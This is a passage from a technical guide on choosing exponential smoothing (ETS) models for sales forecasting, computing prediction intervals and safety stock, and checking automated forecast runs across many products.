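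Choosing a method separately for each series can improve forecasts slightly. In 1988, Gardner and McKenzie proposed a selection rule based only on variances. It assigns simple smoothing if differencing raises the variance of a series, a damped trend if one difference gives the lowest variance, and Holt's undamped trend if two differences do. On data from the first M competition, the rule chose a method simpler than a damped trend for about 40% of the series, and its forecasts were slightly more accurate than those from using a damped trend for every series.

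Which single form is best also depends on the firm. Gardner simulated a US Navy distribution system with more than 50,000 items, using nine years of real demand. At an inventory investment of $420 million, the damped trend cut the average delay in filling backorders by 19%, or six days, compared with the simple smoothing the Navy was using. Management instead kept the delay unchanged and cut the inventory by $30 million. At a British maker of industrial fasteners, Adshead and Price costed three smoothing methods, none with a damped trend, by their effect on stock, shortages and overtime, and simple smoothing clearly performed best.

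### The candidate list

A better list of candidate models should help if the 2002 list was part of the problem. Petropoulos and colleagues tested five lists on 50,045 monthly series from the M, M3 and 100,000-series M4 competitions. They withheld the last 18 months of each series, let the AICc choose a model from each list, and measured the MASE, the computing time and an interval score. The interval score, for which lower is better, is the width of the 95% prediction interval plus 40 times the distance by which an actual value falls outside it, with the total scaled in the same way as the MASE.

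| Candidate list | Models | MASE | Interval score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numerically stable forms | 19 | 1.046 | 2,374.9 | 1.27 |
| Error type matches season type | 16 | 1.047 | 2,374.9 | 1.02 |
| Damped trends only | 12 | 0.979 | 14.9 | 0.90 |
| No multiplicative trends | 15 | 0.947 | 8.26 | 0.80 |
| All three restrictions | 8 | 0.942 | 8.20 | 0.37 |

Removing the four models with multiplicative trends lowered the MASE by 9% and the interval score by a factor of nearly 300. The AICc does not guard against these models because it is based on one-month-ahead forecast errors. A level of 100 growing by 5 units and a level of 100 growing by 5% both give 105 for next month, and the penalty is the same, so a short series contains little evidence to separate them. Eighteen months ahead, the forecasts are 190 and 241. A few good months at the end of a noisy series can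 push the estimated growth to 20 units or 20% a month, and the forecasts are then 460 and 2,662. Prediction intervals widen even faster because the errors multiply too. Damping the growth factor reduces both effects, which is why the third list's results fall in between.

These averages mostly reflect the worst cases. A single series with a MASE of 5,000 would raise the mean over 50,045 series by 0.1, which is about the whole gap between the first list and the fourth. Petropoulos and colleagues describe some of the forecasts as explosive. The longer list may do no harm for a typical product, but a firm with 50,000 products can expect some extreme errors.

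The list of eight contains four additive-error forms, ETS(A,N,N), ETS(A,A_d,N), ETS(A,N,A) and ETS(A,A_d,A), and four multiplicative-error forms, ETS(M,N,N), ETS(M,A_d,N), ETS(M,N,M) and ETS(M,A_d,M). Selecting from it gives a MASE only 0.5% lower than selecting from the fifteen forms that ets() tries by default. In significance tests, it was never worse than another list at any horizon and was better at half of them or more. The time saving is clearer. For 100,000 products, the eight models need about 10 hours on one processor core, compared with about 22 for the fifteen. The selected models were also simpler, with a trend in 51% of the series, compared with 58% when selecting from all 19 candidates.

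Anyone can find a good list by searching long enough, so Petropoulos and colleagues also ran all 337,365 lists that include at least one model of each basic kind (level only, trend only, season only, and both). The list of eight ranked in the top 1%, though it had an advantage because earlier studies of M-competition data had recommended damped trends. They also tested daily Walmart sales, with 28,298 combinations of product and store and thirteen forecast origins over a year. Because the data contained zeros, only additive forms could be used, six from the full list and four from the reduced one. The scaled root mean squared error was 0.713 with the full list and 0.714 with the reduced one, so here dropping the undamped trends saved 31% of the time with almost no loss of accuracy.

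These results make it plausible that the multiplicative trends on the 2002 list caused more of the seven-point gap at 18 periods in Gardner's table than the AIC did. That remains a guess, because Petropoulos and colleagues did not include a benchmark that used a damped trend for every series.

### AIC, BIC and validation

In *Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting*, Billah, King and colleagues compared selection by an information criterion with validation and with always using the most general method. The most general method was smoothing with a trend for annual data, and with a trend and a season for quarterly or monthly data. On simulated series and M3 data, they found an information criterion the best basis for automatic selection, provided it was the AIC, although validation seems the more natural choice because it measures forecast errors directly. Snyder and Ord also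 report that the AIC works slightly better on average than validation. Snyder is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

The poor results of the most general method are compatible with Gardner's findings if the type of trend explains the difference, since always extrapolating a straight line is risky and always extrapolating a damped trend is much less so. Gardner also describes a version of Billah and colleagues' study that compared eight criteria. Two new criteria, designed for groups of series of similar length, did better than the AIC and the BIC. He objects that nobody can tell whether they would have done better than using a damped trend for every series.

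In *Incorporating risk preferences in forecast selection*, Kourentzes and Svetunkov (2025) describe choosing a model by cross-validated squared errors one step ahead as equivalent to choosing it by AIC. Validation leaves less data for fitting, but it lets the forecaster pick the horizon, which they argue should match the decision. However, a long horizon leaves few errors to compare. If a product has 36 months of history and the first forecast is made after month 18, only seven twelve-month-ahead forecasts can be checked, and they overlap so much that they provide much less evidence than seven independent tests would.

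Different criteria often select different models. On the M3 data, AIC and BIC agreed on the exponential smoothing model for about 87% of the annual series, 73% of the quarterly ones and 57% of the monthly ones. This pattern makes sense because annual data allow fewer candidate models, and because BIC's penalty for adding a monthly season is much larger than AIC's, by 33 points with ten years of history. Spiliotis and colleagues, in *On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria* (2023), compared in-sample errors, information criteria and cross-validation for exponential smoothing models on M4 data. They also found significant disagreement, and warn that some criteria favour more or less complex models, which may reduce accuracy.

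Disagreement need not make forecasts much worse, however, because two forms with nearly equal scores often give similar forecasts. Petropoulos and colleagues also reached much the same conclusions about their lists when they used AIC or BIC instead of AICc.

More surprisingly, Spiliotis and colleagues found that in-sample errors can select models effectively without any penalty for complexity, especially when the errors cover only the most recent observations. This is hard to reconcile with the argument against choosing the closest-fitting model. A likely explanation is that an unneeded smoothing parameter often ends up near zero, where it does little harm, while a model form that fitted well five years ago may no longer suit the product. However, the finding comes from M4 series, most of which have long histories, and I would not extend it to two years of monthly sales.

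The amount of noise in a series also matters. A simulation in the electronic companion to *Forecast Selection and Representativeness* compared the AICc with cross-validation and a new criterion, representativeness, which favours forecasts that look like a continuation of the series. The simulated series had 20 or 80 observations, a level of 100 and, in some cases, a trend of 2 per period or a pattern that added 10 in every other period. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0 to 50. When a series was short and noisy but had a real trend or season, the AICc chose the right form less often than the other two criteria. When there was no trend or season, it was the best of the three, because its penalty kept it from selecting one that wasn't there.

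A formula in the companion shows where the AICc gives up. Ignoring estimation error, it favours the seasonal form on average if

log(1 + γ²/4σ²) > 2(n − 1)/((n − 2)(n − 3))

where γ here is the size of the alternating effect and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For γ = 10, the noise has to stay below about 14 with 20 observations and below about 31 with 80. The simulation counted correct choices of form, with fixed patterns that real sales rarely have, and the companion itself cautions that differences on real series should be smaller.

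### Averaging the candidates

When several models have similar scores, a forecaster can average their forecasts. Akaike weights turn the scores into shares. If Δᵢ is the amount by which model i's score exceeds the lowest one, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

Suppose three models for a product have these AICc scores and forecasts for sales twelve months ahead:

| Model | AICc | Δ | exp(−Δ/2) | Weight | Forecast |
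|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N) | 200 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.574 | 107 |
| ETS(A,A_d,N) | 201 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.348 | 115 |
| ETS(A,A,N) | 204 | 4 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 131 |

Selection gives a forecast of 107, the weighted average 111.7 and the simple average 117.7. If next month's sales make the first two models swap AIC scores but leave the forecasts unchanged, selection rises from 107 to 115, while the weighted average rises only to 113.5. A planner who has to explain each change of forecast to a supplier may value that steadiness even if it doesn't improve accuracy. When one model's AIC is at least 10 points lower than the others', that model gets nearly all the weight, and averaging makes no practical difference.

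Kolassa (2011), in *Combining exponential smoothing forecasts using Akaike weights*, tested weights from the AIC, AICc and BIC on real series from the M and M3 data. The weighted combinations gave better point forecasts and interval coverage than the single models selected by the same criteria. They had no consistent advantage over simple combinations such as medians and trimmed means, but the simple combinations sometimes did worse than a single selected model. The example shows a possible reason, since a simple average gives a third of the weight to a straight-line trend that the data hardly support.

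The evidence for averaging in general is older. Makridakis and Winkler, in *Averages of Forecasts*, found that as they added methods, simple averages became more accurate and depended less on which methods were chosen. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, two of which beat the simple average. Good weights are still hard to learn. Montero-Manso and Scharth trained a neural network to weight an ETS and an ARIMA component, and its forecasts beat a plain average of the two for only 48 to 59% of the series, depending on the collection.

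Bagging separates a product's trend and season from the noise, reshuffles blocks of the noise, and recombines the parts into perhaps 100 alternative histories. It then selects a model for each history by AICc and averages the 100 forecasts. If 55 of the histories lead to a model with a trend and 45 to one without, the average falls between the two kinds of forecast. At the speed Petropoulos and colleagues measured for fifteen candidate models, processing 100 histories for each of 100,000 products would take about three months on one core. Few firms could justify that without a clear gain in accuracy on their own withheld data.

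### Judgement

A forecaster can use information that the sales history lacks, such as the loss of a customer. Chatfield and Yar described a procedure for what they called a thoughtful use of exponential smoothing. The forecaster plots the series, deals with outliers and sudden shifts, chooses a form for the trend and seasonality, fits it, and checks whether the one-step errors still contain a pattern. When Gardner wrote in 2005, nobody had tested automatic selection against this procedure on a reasonable number of series.

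The closest tests Gardner reviews gave little support for using judgement. Collopy and Armstrong's expert system had 99 rules and needed a person to identify features of each series. They reported that it forecast 126 annual series better than several alternatives, but Gardner found that using a damped trend for every series was more accurate at all horizons. A later version, which had 64 rules and used no knowledge of the product, did slightly better than the damped trend on M3's annual data and about the same on the rest. Koehler and Murphree chose state-space models for 60 series with some human intervention, but using simple smoothing for every series was significantly more accurate.

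None of these studies gave people information about promotions or contracts, so they provide little evidence about planners who have it. They do suggest that looking at a plot is not enough to beat a robust default, and a firm can't have someone inspect plots of 50,000 series every month.

### Selectors trained on simulated series

A computer can learn to recognize the right form of model from examples, because simulation can produce any number of series whose form is known. Qi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fETSmcs*, simulated 240,000 annual, quarterly and monthly series from the fifteen default models. They calculated 59 features of each series, such as the strength of its seasonality, and trained three classifiers, one for each letter of the model's label. For a new series, the software calculates the features, predicts the three letters and fits only the model they specify.

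On 48,000 held-out simulated series, the classifiers identified the full model label in 63.5% of cases, compared with 55.5% for the AICc. The trend was the hardest letter of the label to identify, with the classifiers correct in 74% of cases and the AICc in 70%. Many of the model forms produce almost the same forecasts, so the AICc's failure to identify the true model in nearly half the cases is less serious than it sounds.

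Qi and colleagues then forecast real series, with the following average results.

| Series | MASE, AICc | MASE, classifiers | Interval score, AICc | Interval score, classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, 23,000 annual | 3.444 | 3.381 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| M4, 24,000 quarterly | 1.161 | 1.160 | 9.45 | 9.92 |
| M4, 48,000 monthly | 0.948 | 0.935 | 8.30 | 8.54 |
| Hospital, 767 monthly | 0.808 | 0.786 | 5.51 | 5.47 |

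The classifiers' eight-point lead in recovering labels improved forecast accuracy by 0.1 to 2.7%. On individual series, the two methods were nearly even. In the monthly M4 data, the classifiers were significantly better in 22.8% of cases and significantly worse in 22.2%. The prediction intervals got worse on M4, mainly because the classifiers assigned multiplicative errors to some unusual series, which made their intervals very wide.

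The stronger argument for the classifiers is speed. Forecasting the M4 series took 955 seconds with the classifiers and 5,782 seconds with the AICc. Training the classifiers took almost three hours, but this was done only once. But the classifiers don't provide scores for the candidate models, so a planner can't see how close the runner-up was.

Montero-Manso and Scharth also trained a neural network to choose among additive forms, and tested it on 128,000 simulated series. It identified the seasonal period correctly in 97.8% of cases, against 94.5% for the AICc. When a series had no trend, the network wrongly selected a trend in about 2% of cases and the AICc in about 23%, although the network missed slightly more real trends. They did not test the network on real data, and the simulated test series came from the same settings as its training data. Half of the starting trends in those settings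 exceeded five standard deviations of the noise per period, far steeper than the trends of most products. A network trained on such series could well miss a faint but real trend.

They did test a different network on real data, one that forecasts directly instead of selecting a model. Its average error on the 1,001 series of the first M competition was 17.3%, lower than that of any of the five 2002 fitting rules but higher than the 16.2% for the damped trend in Gardner's table. The comparison is rough because they left out two observations for which percentage errors don't work.

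A selector that works well on simulated series can do less well on real ones. In 2000 Nigel Meade built a selector from regressions on features of simulated series. It consistently found the best forecasting method for new simulated series, but on the first M competition's data its choices ranked only fifth by median error and second by mean error.

### Rules for common situations

- For a large range of monthly products with several years of history, use the AICc with the eight-model list, or with the fifteen defaults if computing time is no concern. Leave multiplicative trends switched off in any system that runs unattended.
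- For annual data, or for decisions a year or more ahead, run a damped trend for every series next to the selected models. Compare the two on withheld data at the horizon of the decision, pooling the errors of all products, because thousands of products give a reliable average even if each contributes only a few errors. Without time for that test, use the damped trend.
- For a short, noisy history of a product with a known season, fix the seasonal letter by hand.
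- If the leading scores lie within two or three points of each other, average the forecasts with Akaike weights. The software has already fitted the models, so this costs almost nothing.
- For daily sales with many zeros, the four additive forms without an undamped trend are enough.
- If fitting every candidate takes too long even with eight models, a trained classifier can choose the form, but check its prediction intervals on withheld data before setting safety stock from them.

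## Producing forecasts and prediction intervals

A selected model comes with estimated parameters and the level, trend and seasonal values at the end of the last observed month. Forecasts for later months follow from these and an assumption about future errors.

### Point forecasts and means

For a point forecast, the software sets every future error to zero and runs the state equations forward. The seasonal product that sold 300 units in December ended that month with a level of 205.7, a trend of 2.6 and a December factor of 1.409. If its February factor is 0.7, ETS(M,A,M) forecasts (205.7 + 2 × 2.6) × 0.7 = 148 units for February and (205.7 + 12 × 2.6) × 1.409 = 334 for the next December.

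In most ETS models the point forecast is also the mean of the forecast distribution, because future errors average zero, and so do products of errors from different months. This holds for ETS(M,A,N), whose mean two months ahead is exactly the point forecast, ℓₙ + 2bₙ. The textbook page *7.7 Forecasting with ETS models* uses this model as an example, yet it makes an exception for multiplicative errors.

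A multiplicative trend is a real exception. Two months ahead, ETS(M,M,N) gives

yₙ₊₂ = ℓₙbₙ²(1 + αεₙ₊₁)(1 + βεₙ₊₁)(1 + εₙ₊₂)

The error εₙ₊₁ appears twice, and its square has mean σ², so the mean is the point forecast times 1 + αβσ². With α = 0.3, β = 0.05 and relative errors of 10%, the mean is about 1.5% above the point forecast after twelve months and nearly 10% above it after two years. A multiplicative season has a similar effect, but only beyond one full cycle, because each month's factor is already known until then. With γ = 0.1, the gap in the second year is 0.03%, which is too small to matter for planning.

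The difference between mean and median forecasts matters to a firm that adds up forecasts across products, because the means add up to the mean of the total, but the medians generally don't add up to its median.

### The variance of a forecast

In ETS(A,N,N), each future error moves the level permanently by α times its size. Sales h months ahead are therefore

yₙ₊ₕ = ℓₙ + α(εₙ₊₁ + … + εₙ₊ₕ₋₁) + εₙ₊ₕ

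The level ℓₙ is known, so only the future errors contribute to the variance. Each of the h − 1 errors before the target month contributes α²σ², and the target month's own error contributes σ². The errors are independent, so the total variance is σ²(1 + (h − 1)α²).

In the running example with α = 0.3, the squared errors average 195.2/6 = 32.5, which makes σ about 5.7. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the forecast, so the half-width is 11.2 units for month 7 and 12.6 for month 10, four months ahead. The chance of selling more than 120 units next month, which the planner wanted to know, is about 1%, if one trusts a σ estimated from six observations.

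A trend widens the interval faster. An error raises the level by α and the trend by β times its size, so j months later its effect has grown to α + jβ. The variance of ETS(A,A,N) is

σ²(1 + (α + β)² + (α + 2β)² + … + (α + (h − 1)β)²)

The next table gives the half-widths of 95% prediction intervals for σ = 5.7, α = 0.3, β = 0.05 and φ = 0.9. For the naive forecast, the standard deviation of the forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon h.

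| Months ahead | ETS(A,N,N) | ETS(A,A_d,N) | ETS(A,A,N) | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 22.4 |
| 12 | 15.8 | 21.8 | 25.6 | 38.7 |
| 24 | 19.6 | 34.0 | 52.6 | 54.8 |

In practice each model has its own σ. The trend model fitted to the running example had a sum of squared errors of 86, so its σ is only 3.8. Its interval is narrower than simple smoothing's for the first ten months and wider after that.

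In a monthly model without a trend, an additive seasonal component adds nothing to the forecast variance in the first year, because those forecasts use seasonal values already estimated from the data. From month 13 it adds σ²γ(2α + γ) for each completed year, or 0.07σ² with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. *7.7 Forecasting with ETS models* gives the variance formulas for all six additive models, but uses σₕ for both the variance and the standard deviation in the interval formula. Readers need to take the square root of the variance before calculating the interval.

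### Formulas and simulated paths

Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2001), in *Prediction Intervals for Exponential Smoothing State Space Models*, derived exact variances for fifteen models, the same fifteen that R's ets() function tries by default. They fall into three classes:

- The six fully additive models have variances like those above and normal forecast distributions.
- Six models combine a multiplicative error with an additive trend and season, or with neither. The size of each future error depends on the level and other states at that time, so the variance formula has to account for their uncertainty too. For ETS(M,N,N) the variance is ℓₙ²((1 + σ²)(1 + α²σ²)ʰ⁻¹ − 1). With relative errors of 5%, this is almost exactly the additive formula multiplied by the squared level.
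- ETS(M,N,M), ETS(M,A,M) and ETS(M,A_d,M) also multiply by a seasonal factor. Gardner calls some of the exact equations tedious, though approximations exist.

Software does not always use the exact results. Oracle's *Prediction Intervals* describes an approximate correction for models with multiplicative errors and additive components, and simulation for models with multiplicative seasonality.

Simulation works for every model. For the running example it goes as follows:

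1. Start from the final level of 106.6.
2. Draw next month's error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.7. Suppose it is +4.
3. Calculate that month's sales, 110.6, and the new level, 107.8.
4. Draw the next error and continue from the new level. An error of −6 gives sales of 101.8 and a level of 106.0. Carry on to the last month needed.
5. Repeat the whole path many times. R's forecast package uses 5,000 paths by default.
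6. For each month, sort the simulated sales and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which leave 125 of the 5,000 paths outside on each side.

A bootstrap replaces the normal draws in step 2 with random draws from the model's past errors. This preserves any skewness or heavy tails, but requires enough errors to draw from. The six errors in the running example average +3.7, so unless the software centres them first, the simulated level climbs by about 1.1 units a month even though the model has no trend. The draws also cannot exceed the largest past error, 9.8 units.

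### Intervals for a growing product

The choice between additive and multiplicative errors affects the interval most when sales have grown. For the earlier product whose forecasts rose from 100 to 400, the additive model's single standard deviation of 14.6 units gives a 95% interval of ±29. When forecasts are near 400, the errors have a standard deviation of 20, so this interval contains only about 85% of outcomes. The multiplicative model gives the correct interval of ±39.

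If sales double again before anyone refits the model, the additive interval contains barely half of the outcomes. If sales instead fall back to 100, the interval is about three times as wide as it should be.

The choice between additive and multiplicative errors matters much less for a product with a steady level. Gardner describes a simulation in which researchers generated demand with multiplicative errors and no trend or season, then fitted simple smoothing with each error type. Stock levels and the share of demand met from stock hardly differed between the two, except after a major step change in demand.

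### Safety stock over a lead time

A planner who orders stock that takes four months to arrive needs the distribution of total demand over those four months. Robert Brown's original rule multiplied the one-month standard deviation by the square root of the lead time, which in this case is √4 = 2. Snyder, Koehler and Ord (1998), in *Lead Time Demand for Simple Exponential Smoothing*, show that this is correct only when α is zero. Otherwise, an error in the first month changes the level, which affects every later month of the lead time.

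With α = 0.3, an error of one unit in month 1 adds 1 unit to that month's sales and 0.3 to each of the next three, for a total of 1.9. Errors in months 2, 3 and 4 add 1.6, 1.3 and 1. The variance of total demand is

σ²(1.9² + 1.6² + 1.3² + 1²) = 8.86σ²

and the standard deviation is 2.98σ, almost 50% more than the square-root rule gives. Adding up the variances of the four monthly forecasts doesn't work either. It gives 2.13σ, because it treats the monthly forecast errors as independent when they share the same changes in level. For a lead time of h months, the general factor is

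√(h + αh(h − 1)(1 + α(2h − 1)/6))

| Lead time, months | Square-root rule | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 2.98 | 3.67 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 3.09 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.67 | 7.92 | 11.24 |

Gardner's review gives the same formula but overstates the error of the old rule. For α = 0.2, it reports that the correct standard deviation is more than twice the traditional one for two periods and almost four times for six, but the formula gives ratios of 1.10 and 1.54.

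In the running example, expected demand over four months is 4 × 106.6 = 426 units, and its standard deviation is 2.98 × 5.7 = 17.0. To run out of stock in only 5% of lead times, the planner needs a safety stock of 1.645 × 17.0 = 28 units and should order up to 454. The square-root rule gives a safety stock of 19 units, and the product would then run out in about 13% of lead times. Where software offers only the square-root rule, √h × (1 + α(h − 1)/2) is an easy replacement for its √h multiplier. It gives 2.9 here, compared with the 2.98 used above, and Snyder and colleagues show that it is never more than about 13% too low.

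The factor for simple smoothing also applies to a trend with a constant slope. A changing slope raises the factor, to 3.27 in this example with β = 0.05. Snyder, Koehler and colleagues (2002), in *Exponential smoothing for inventory control*, give formulas for many other smoothing methods. Many of the variances depend on the trend and season, so a firm can hold more safety stock before busy months than before quiet ones. A planner can get the same result by simulating sales paths, adding up the lead-time sales on each path, and taking the 95th percentile of the totals.

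### How often the intervals contain the outcome

These calculations assume that the model is right and its parameters are known. In the 2002 tests on M and M3 competition data, nominal 95% ETS intervals contained between 71% and 87% of the withheld observations, according to Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014). If the forecast errors were normal, the intervals would have needed to be about 30 to 85% wider to reach 95% coverage.

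The post lists four sources of uncertainty: the random errors, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process will continue as before. Standard intervals usually allow only for the random errors.

The running example shows how much the parameters can affect the width of the interval. With the estimates α = 0.51 and a starting level of 101.9, the sum of squared errors is 167.1. Dividing by the six observations and taking the square root gives σ = 5.3, and so a half-width of 10.3 for next month. A regression-style correction for the two estimated quantities divides by four instead and replaces 1.96 with the Student's t value of 2.78, which raises the half-width to 17.9. Further ahead, the value of α also matters. With σ = 5.7, the half-width at twelve months is 11.8 for α = 0.1 and 24.9 for α = 0.6, and six months of data are too few to rule out either value.

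Parameter uncertainty matters less at short horizons when the history is longer, but it can still matter at long horizons. For a naive forecast with a constant drift, the textbook page *3.5 Prediction intervals* gives a standard deviation of σ√(h(1 + h/T)), where T is the number of observations. With 50 observations and a forecast 40 periods ahead, allowing for uncertainty in the drift makes the interval 34% wider.

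Selection adds to the problem because the software reports the winning model's interval as if that model had been the only candidate. In the earlier Akaike weights example, ETS(A,N,N) had a weight of only 57%, and the three models' forecasts ranged from 107 to 131. An interval based on the winner alone does not account for that range. A simulation could account for uncertainty in both the parameters and the selection by choosing and fitting a model for each of many alternative histories, then drawing future paths from each one. In 2014 Hyndsight described this as possible but almost never done, because it took too long to compute.

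Assuming a normal distribution is another weakness, since real sales have more extreme months than it allows for. Gardner expected analytical intervals to be too narrow for this reason. Changes in the series also make intervals too narrow, and may be the hardest cause to remedy. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, notes that forecasts are often less accurate than the fit to past data suggests. No formula based on past data can allow for a competitor that opens next year.

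### Intervals from past errors

One way to correct a prediction interval is to keep the point forecast and set the interval's width from the model's past errors. In 1988 Gardner did this with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. A 95% interval then extends 4.47 standard deviations either side of the forecast, instead of the 1.96 used under a normal distribution. Coverage on the M competition data was very close to the targets, but Chatfield objected that such intervals were sometimes too wide to be useful. Taylor and Bunn later used quantile regression to estimate the interval limits directly from fitted errors at different horizons. Gardner calls their results on simulated and M competition data excellent.

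These methods can use either in-sample or out-of-sample errors. In-sample errors are available as soon as the model is fitted, but are usually too small. Out-of-sample errors are more realistic, but require refitting the model at many past dates. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, using 14,407 monthly M4 series, each 27 years long, with the last year withheld. They produced the ETS forecasts using the ets() function with its default settings, including normal forecast distributions.

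The researchers then replaced the normal distribution in four ways. Historical simulation adds the quantiles of past errors to the point forecast. Conformal prediction uses the quantiles of absolute errors, which makes the interval symmetric. Quantile regression lets the error quantiles depend on the size of the forecast, and GARCH, a model from finance, lets the error variance change over time. All four methods used one-month-ahead errors, and the researchers scaled the results to longer horizons with the ETS variance.

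The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole forecast distribution lies from the observed value. The table shows the average reduction in CRPS compared with the default ETS distributions.

| Method | In-sample errors | Out-of-sample errors |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 3.25% | 1.76% |
| Conformal prediction | 3.14% | 1.79% |
| Quantile regression | 0.52% | 2.30% |
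| GARCH | 0.21% | 0.02% |

In-sample errors gave the better result in three of the four ETS comparisons and in all eight comparisons for ARIMA and the Theta method (a form of simple smoothing with a fixed drift). For ETS, the advantage of using in-sample errors with historical simulation and conformal prediction grew with the forecast horizon.

The CRPS is not very sensitive to the width of a distribution, so gains of 3% may be larger than they look. If errors are normal, widening a 95% interval that covers only 87% of outcomes to its proper width lowers the score by 1.4%. The reduction is 6.3% if the interval initially covers 71%. Zaborowski and colleagues did not report coverage, so their results don't show how much of the shortfall the methods remove.

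The saving in computing time is much clearer. Fitting ETS once took 0.45 seconds per series, while producing the out-of-sample errors took 83 seconds. For 100,000 products with series of this length, that is 12.5 hours compared with 96 days on one processor core. Historical simulation itself added 0.2 milliseconds. A firm that has stored its past forecasts already has out-of-sample errors, so it would save no computing time.

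The comparison slightly favoured in-sample errors, because the out-of-sample method had 72 fewer errors. Few products have 27 years of sales, and with only two or three years, a seasonal model's in-sample errors understate its forecast errors much more. Historical simulation on in-sample errors is an easy improvement on the normal distribution for products with long histories, but this study offers little guidance for products with short ones.

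### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction can also guarantee an interval's average coverage, whatever the model and the error distribution. Given n past out-of-sample errors, a 90% interval extends to each side of the forecast by the kth smallest absolute error, where k is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 19 errors, k is 18. The interval then contains the next observation at least 90% of the time, on average, if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Errors in sales forecasts often violate this condition, for instance when demand becomes more volatile.

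The guarantee also depends on having enough errors. A 90% interval requires at least nine, and a 95% interval at least 19. Collecting 19 errors for forecasts twelve months ahead requires 30 months of withheld data, so if the first fit uses two years of sales, a product needs four and a half years in total.

Some software produces a prediction interval even when it has too few past errors to reach the target coverage. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, tested thirteen packages on independent data, where the coverage guarantee must hold. Two forecasting libraries, run with their default of two calibration windows, produced 90% intervals that covered only 63% of outcomes. The larger of two past errors exceeds the next error only two-thirds of the time, so no choice of quantile could have reached 90%. Manokhin is promoting a rival package, but readers can verify the two-thirds limit without relying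 on the test results.

Online conformal methods adjust the width of the interval as new observations arrive. In a simple form, the interval widens by nine steps when an observation falls outside it and narrows by one step when an observation falls inside, so the width settles only when about one in ten falls outside. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) tested six more elaborate versions around automatic ETS forecasts of hourly bicycle hires in Washington, DC. For forecasts one hour ahead with a 90% target, coverage was between 88.6% and 90.7%, although hires changed greatly between summer and winter. The average interval was 562 to 610 rides wide, compared with 327 to 358 rides for similar coverage when the same methods were applied to forecasts from a small neural network. The ETS intervals were wider because calibration corrects the width of an interval but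 not the accuracy of the forecast at its centre.

Monthly data provide only twelve errors a year, compared with 168 a week for hourly data. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) uses a series closer to what a business planner would forecast, spending on eating out in Victoria, Australia. The forecasts were the average of those from an ARIMA model, an ETS model and an ETS model fitted to seasonally adjusted data. Two conformal methods designed for multi-step forecasts had close to 90% coverage up to five steps ahead. Another method, SPCI, gave narrower intervals, but their coverage was too low at every horizon and fell further short at longer ones.

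## Running ETS on many series: checks, failures and repairs

In a run over 50,000 products, automatic checks have to find the few hundred models that need a planner's attention.

### The routine

For monthly data, a full run has six steps:

1. Clean the sales history. Fill in months missing from the file, and separate months when nobody wanted the product from months when the firm had none to sell.
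2. Set the seasonal period, which is 13 instead of 12 for a firm that reports in four-week periods.
3. Fit the candidate models and select one for each product.
4. Check the selected model's residuals, which are its one-step errors on the fitting data.
5. Compare its forecasts with the seasonal naive forecast on withheld months.
6. Rank the products that fail a check by the money at stake, and send the top of the list to a planner.

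If a model is right, its residuals are independent, so the sign of one error doesn't help predict the sign of the next. Simple exponential smoothing fails this check when a product's sales grow steadily. Each month the level changes by α times the error, so to follow a trend of 2 units a month with α = 0.3, the errors must average about 6.7 units, and the forecasts are nearly always too low. A correlation between residuals twelve months apart suggests instead that the model lacks a seasonal component.

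With 60 residuals from a correct model, the autocorrelation at any one lag falls outside ±0.25 about 5% of the time. Across 50,000 products, this produces about 2,500 false alarms at each lag, so ranking the products works better than testing each one. Moderate autocorrelation also reduces accuracy only slightly. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.25, a model that used it would reduce the standard deviation of next month's error by only 3%.

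| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals on one side for many months | Missing trend, or a recent level shift | A damped trend, or a regressor for the shift |
| Residuals correlated at lag 12 | Missing season | Fix the seasonal letter by hand |
| α near 1 | Frequent level shifts, or a non-seasonal model following the season | Check lag 12 before accepting it |
| α near 0 and residuals that drift | Failed parameter search | Refit from another starting point |
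| Next year's total far from last year's | A trend fitted to a few unusual months | A damped trend, or none |

The last check needs only the forecasts and last year's sales. A level of 100 with a trend of −9 gives a plausible forecast for next month but a negative one for month 12. Flagging any product whose forecast for the next year is more than 50% above or below last year's total will catch this early.

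The naive comparison is a useful check because the naive forecast can be hard to beat. According to Foresight, a practitioner journal, surprisingly few participants in the 2024 VN1 forecasting competition beat it. For a single product, one year of withheld months is weak evidence, because two equally accurate methods would each do better about half the time. But if the selected models are less accurate than the naive forecast for 80% of the products in a category, something is probably wrong with the data or the settings.

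### Short histories

The number of observations needed to fit a model depends on how many parameters the model has and how noisy the sales are. *Forecasting very short time series* therefore rejects the fixed minimum, often 30, that some textbooks give. A few months of data may be enough to estimate a usable level for a steady product, while an erratic seasonal product may need many years.

With two years of monthly data, the AICc almost never selects a seasonal model. A planner can impose one, but the seasonal factors will be noisy. If monthly noise is 20% of sales, a factor estimated from two years of data has a standard error of about 14%.

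Using the average seasonal factors of a product group reduces that noise. If 40 products share a seasonal pattern and have independent noise, the standard error of their average factor is about 2%. The planner divides the new product's sales by the group's factors, fits a non-seasonal model to the result, and multiplies the forecasts by the same factors.

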